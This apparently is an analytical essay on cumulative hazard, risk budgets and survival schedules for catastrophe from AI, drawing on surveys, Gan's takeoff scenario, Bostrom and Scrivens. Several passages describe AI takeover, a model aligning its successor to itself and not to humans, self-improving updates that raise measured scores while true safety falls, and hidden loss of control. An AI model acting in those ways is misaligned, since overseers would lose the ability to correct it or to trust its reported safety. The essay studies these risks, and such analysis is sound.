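| AI progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
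| Rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Slow | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| No condition | 0.067% | 0.086% | not reported |

With rapid progress, the implied hazard stays level until 2050 and is then about half as high for the rest of the century. With slow progress, it more than doubles before falling.

These figures are rough because the median answers for different dates may come from different people, and experts tend to give round numbers. If the median for 2100 in the rapid case had been 14% instead of 10%, the implied hazard would have been about the same after 2050 as before it.

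The figures are also consistent with opposite conclusions about the long run. In the rapid case, a hazard that falls by about 2% a year from 2031 onwards matches both later intervals and leaves an 87% chance of never having such a catastrophe. A harmonic hazard, equal to 7.5% divided by the number of years since late 2003, also matches both intervals but makes an eventual catastrophe certain. After 2100, the harmonic hazard would take about a million years to halve the chance of having avoided a catastrophe, so no survey about this century could distinguish the two.

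The falling hazard also does not show that the experts expect AI to become safer. Someone who assigned an 87% chance to no risk at all and a 13% chance to a constant hazard of 2% a year would forecast a 1.1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 5.1% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100. These figures are almost exactly the median answers for rapid progress. The implied hazard falls only because each safe decade would make the dangerous case less likely.

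Repeating the survey would help only if people compare forecasts over periods of equal length. With a constant hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 was 4.8% in mid-2026 and will be 3.9% at the end of 2030, only because fewer years will remain. Asking every five years about the next five years would avoid this problem, but changes in the forecast would still reflect both real improvements in safety and what forecasters have learned from survival.

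The experts' written reasons are more useful for judging the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Such laws could lower the hazard, but for it to keep falling, governments would have to keep strengthening the protections, even during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

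## What does the condition say about the coming decades?

The condition alone implies almost nothing about any particular century, since the hazards of a hundred years do not affect whether the total hazard over all time is finite. The coming century could therefore be very safe or very dangerous whether or not humanity has a chance of surviving forever. A critic could reasonably say the result has no practical use, since no government, company or person plans for infinite time.

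The objection applies to the condition's verdict on whether indefinite survival is possible, but not to the sum used to reach it. Adding up only the hazards before a given date is enough to estimate the chance of surviving until then, which is useful to people who won't live to see the long-run outcome.

### Four schedules

Two of the schedules in this table meet the condition and two fail it:

| Hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
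|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 20%, falls by 10% a year | 25% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 20% a year | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1%/n in year n | 97% | 95% | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| Constant, 1 in a million a year | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 0 |

A world can have a chance of surviving forever and still be dangerous. The first schedule leaves such a chance, but three-quarters of the worlds that follow it are lost within ten years. The last schedule makes eventual catastrophe certain, yet almost everyone alive today would choose it for themselves and their grandchildren. It gives a better chance of survival than the second schedule for about 50,000 years, and than the first for about 2.1 million. The harmonic schedule gives a better chance than the first for more than 10^91 years.

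Whether the condition holds does matter to someone who cares as much about distant generations as about the next few. That person might prefer the second schedule to the last, accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe this century in return for a 95% chance of an unlimited future. Someone who cares only about this century would refuse that trade.

### State hazard and step hazard

All four schedules assume that the danger returns every year forever. The distinction between state and step hazards, which apparently comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls this into question. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state hazard comes from being in a certain situation, so the total risk grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step hazard comes from moving to a new situation, and its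 total risk need not depend on how long the move takes. The article suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step hazard.

If all the danger from AI came from a finite number of steps, the total hazard would be finite even if the hazard never declined. The chance of survival would then depend only on the size of that total. For example, three steps with hazards of 20%, 10% and 5% leave a 68% chance of survival, whether they take three years or three centuries.

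Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers a picture of this kind to Hellman's revolver. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The surgery is a single risky step, while the illness is a state hazard that lasts as long as the patient waits. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If future generations also count, much more is lost when the surgery fails.

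AI probably involves both kinds of hazard. In Gan's model, a system in use creates a state hazard, because each month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system creates a step hazard, because nobody yet knows that system's properties. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard from existing systems continues. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption that stagnation is perfectly safe.

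Delay therefore helps mainly when people use the time to learn. One rule that Gan studies limits capability research to 7.7% of a company's computing power and reserves 25% for safety research. This extends an 18-month period of rapid development to 30 months. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points if the safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but raises it by 5.4 points if the research achieves nothing.

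A company that pauses for a year at the start can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything during the pause. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the company can later pass through the more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the company then spends the year with a more dangerous system.

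### The 75% takeoff

The AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, shows how to put a short, dangerous period on the same scale as an endless one. Gan converts the probability into a cumulative hazard:

−ln(1 − 0.75) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The 40% chance that the AI Futures Project thinks regulation could achieve corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51.

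A constant hazard would have to be about 7.4% a month to produce a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months. Gan instead assumes that the danger rises steeply with capability. The hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. One month at the final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. A forecaster who saw the first year pass without disaster would have lived through only a small part of the total hazard.

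These numbers follow from one group's judgements and from Gan's choice of curve, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also cites much lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. These percentages correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.29 and 0.05 to 0.11, respectively.

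Cumulative hazard also makes it easier to compare safety measures across such different forecasts. In Gan's paper on dividing computing power, moving some of it from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. The first reduction is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the cumulative hazard falls by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on how much a measure would help.

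### Does the danger end with the takeoff?

The figure of 1.39 covers the whole danger from AI only if the hazard disappears once AI outperforms top human experts and the takeoff ends. Gan assumes it does, reasoning that an AI at that level could help align its successors if it is still under human control. AI Futures Project makes a related argument for slowing down late in the takeoff, when time is worth more because the systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance.

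The assumption can be reasonable even if the hazard never falls exactly to zero. If the first new system after the takeoff carried a 1% hazard, and each generation helped to halve the hazard of the next, all the generations together would add only 0.02 to the 1.39.

But the helper may not be trustworthy. AI Futures Project itself warns that a model might try to align the next model to itself instead of to humans. *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, treats the end of the takeoff as a temporary stopping point. As Gan describes it, the two countries would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume development in 2040, with each stronger system after that being another step.

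Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, takes this view to its limit, with a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and has no natural point at which to stop. Every change is a step. To have a chance of never accepting an unsafe one, the system needs a safety check whose error probabilities have a finite sum. (Scrivens says that such a system is "almost surely" safe, which is too strong. A finite sum gives it a positive chance, which may be small.)

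Tests may not reveal whether the steps are getting safer, either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a formal model in which accepted updates raise a system's measured score in every round while its true score falls. If the score were a measure of safety, a controlled AI and its human supervisors could both believe they were making each generation safer while making it less safe.

The end of the danger could also be hard to recognise. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that extinction might follow an AI takeover immediately, or only later, when a misaligned system learns something new or gains a capability. Gan already counts the irreversible loss of control as the catastrophe, so a later extinction would not add to the total. But if the loss of control were hidden at first, people might believe they had come through safely.

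The chance of survival depends heavily on whether state hazard vanishes after the takeoff. At the end of Gan's full-speed takeoff, state hazard is about 0.6 a month, half of the total hazard rate. If it instead falls by 8.3% a month as safety research continues, it adds about 7 to the cumulative hazard, five times as much as the takeoff, and the chance of survival is about 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 4. The cumulative hazard is still finite, so this scenario meets the summability condition.

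Gan tests a less extreme version, in which state hazard continues after the takeoff but the overall chance of catastrophe at full speed stays at 75%. This assumption changes which policies look best. A ceiling on the monthly hazard, set to delay development by a year, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 points if the danger ends with the takeoff and by 52 points if it continues. Most of the delay comes late in the takeoff, and what researchers learn in that time protects people throughout the period that follows.

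### A lifetime budget

One practical use of the condition is to set a limit on the total hazard and divide that limit among all future periods. If the hazards never add up to more than 5%, the chance of surviving forever is at least 95%.

An equal share for every year would be zero, because there is no last year. The shares have to shrink. In a geometric division, the first year gets a fraction 1 − r of the budget and each later share is r times the one before. With r = 0.8, this is Garwin's schedule. In a 1/n² division, the first share is 5% divided by 1.645, the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on:

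| Year | Geometric allowance | Budget left | 1/n² allowance | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 3.04% | 1.96% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.76% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 0.54% | 0.03% | 0.29% |
| 100 | 2.5 in a trillion | almost none | 3 in a million | 0.03% |

The geometric division allows more risk in the second year than the 1/n² division, but almost none after a century. The 1/n² division leaves more of the budget for distant years. Neither would suit a danger that peaks late, as in Gan's scenario, but a regulator could save most of the budget for that stage, because only the sum of the yearly risks matters.

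*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a budget for a more ordinary problem. The system it describes modifies itself only when a statistical test indicates an improvement, and the goal is to keep the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement to at most 5%. Attempt k gets an allowance of 5%/(k(k + 1)), so the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k allowances add up to 5% × k/(k + 1), which never reaches 5%. Equal or harmonic shares work only if the developers fix the number of attempts in advance.

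Smaller allowances require stronger evidence, though the amount needed can grow slowly. By the thousandth attempt, the allowance has fallen to 1 in 20 million. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of a given size then requires only about 2.7 times as many test results as on the first attempt. This is possible because they can repeat an ordinary test as often as they like, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that way.

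If developers can't gather more evidence about each change, a strict budget can stop almost all progress. Scrivens considers a check that classifies proposed changes by a score, when the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap. Suppose the two averages are one standard deviation apart. A threshold strict enough to accept only one in a million unsafe changes then accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. Over a million proposals, those errors use up a budget of 1, which is already very loose. A budget of 5% reduces the safe changes accepted to about eight in a million. A method that can prove changes safe avoids the problem because it uses none of the budget. Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided certain estimated bounds on the model's behaviour were correct.

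A budget for AI development as a whole would be far stricter than the monthly ceiling discussed earlier. Gan calculates that the scenario's ceiling, together with the deadline for development, guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below about 77%. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling can raise the risk by 20 percentage points, because companies spend much longer at a moderately dangerous level. A budget would prevent that by limiting the cumulative hazard directly.

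At full speed, the companies in Gan's scenario would use up a 5% lifetime risk budget in just under seven months. Gan's policy of starting with a year of pure safety research could stay within that budget. Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as assumed, but 8% if it is only 69% as productive. Even in the 2% case, at most 3 percentage points of the budget would remain for everything after the takeoff.

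A lifetime budget works only if nobody resets it, which is hard to enforce. Each surviving generation could correctly say that the old risks have passed and allow itself a new 5%. If governments reset the budget every 50 years and people used all of it each time, the chance of survival would halve about every 675 years.

### Lowering the hazard or speeding its decline

A safety measure can lower the hazard now or make it fall faster afterwards. In a geometric schedule, halving every year's hazard reduces the total hazard over all years by as much as doubling the yearly percentage cut, but halving helps sooner. If the hazard starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, either change raises the chance of eventual survival from 12% to about 35%. The chance of surviving the first ten years is 51% with the halved hazard and 39% with the faster decline. The halving has to last, though, because lowering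 only the first year's hazard to 10% raises the chance of eventual survival only to 13.6%.

In a harmonic schedule, halving the hazard can never produce a chance of eventual survival, whereas even a slightly steeper decline can:

| Hazard in year n | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%/n | 59% | 37% | 24% | 0 |
| Halved: 5%/n | 77% | 61% | 49% | 0 |
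| Slightly steeper: 10%/n^1.1 | 65% | 51% | 44% | 34% |

Yet the halved hazard gives the better chance of survival for about the first 26 million years, so it is the better choice for anyone concerned with the coming decades. A larger change in the exponent would overtake halving much sooner. With a hazard of 10%/n², the chance of survival overtakes that under the halved hazard in year 14 and never falls below 84%. A developer choosing between a safeguard that halves the hazard now and research that would make it fall faster therefore needs to know how much faster it would fall.
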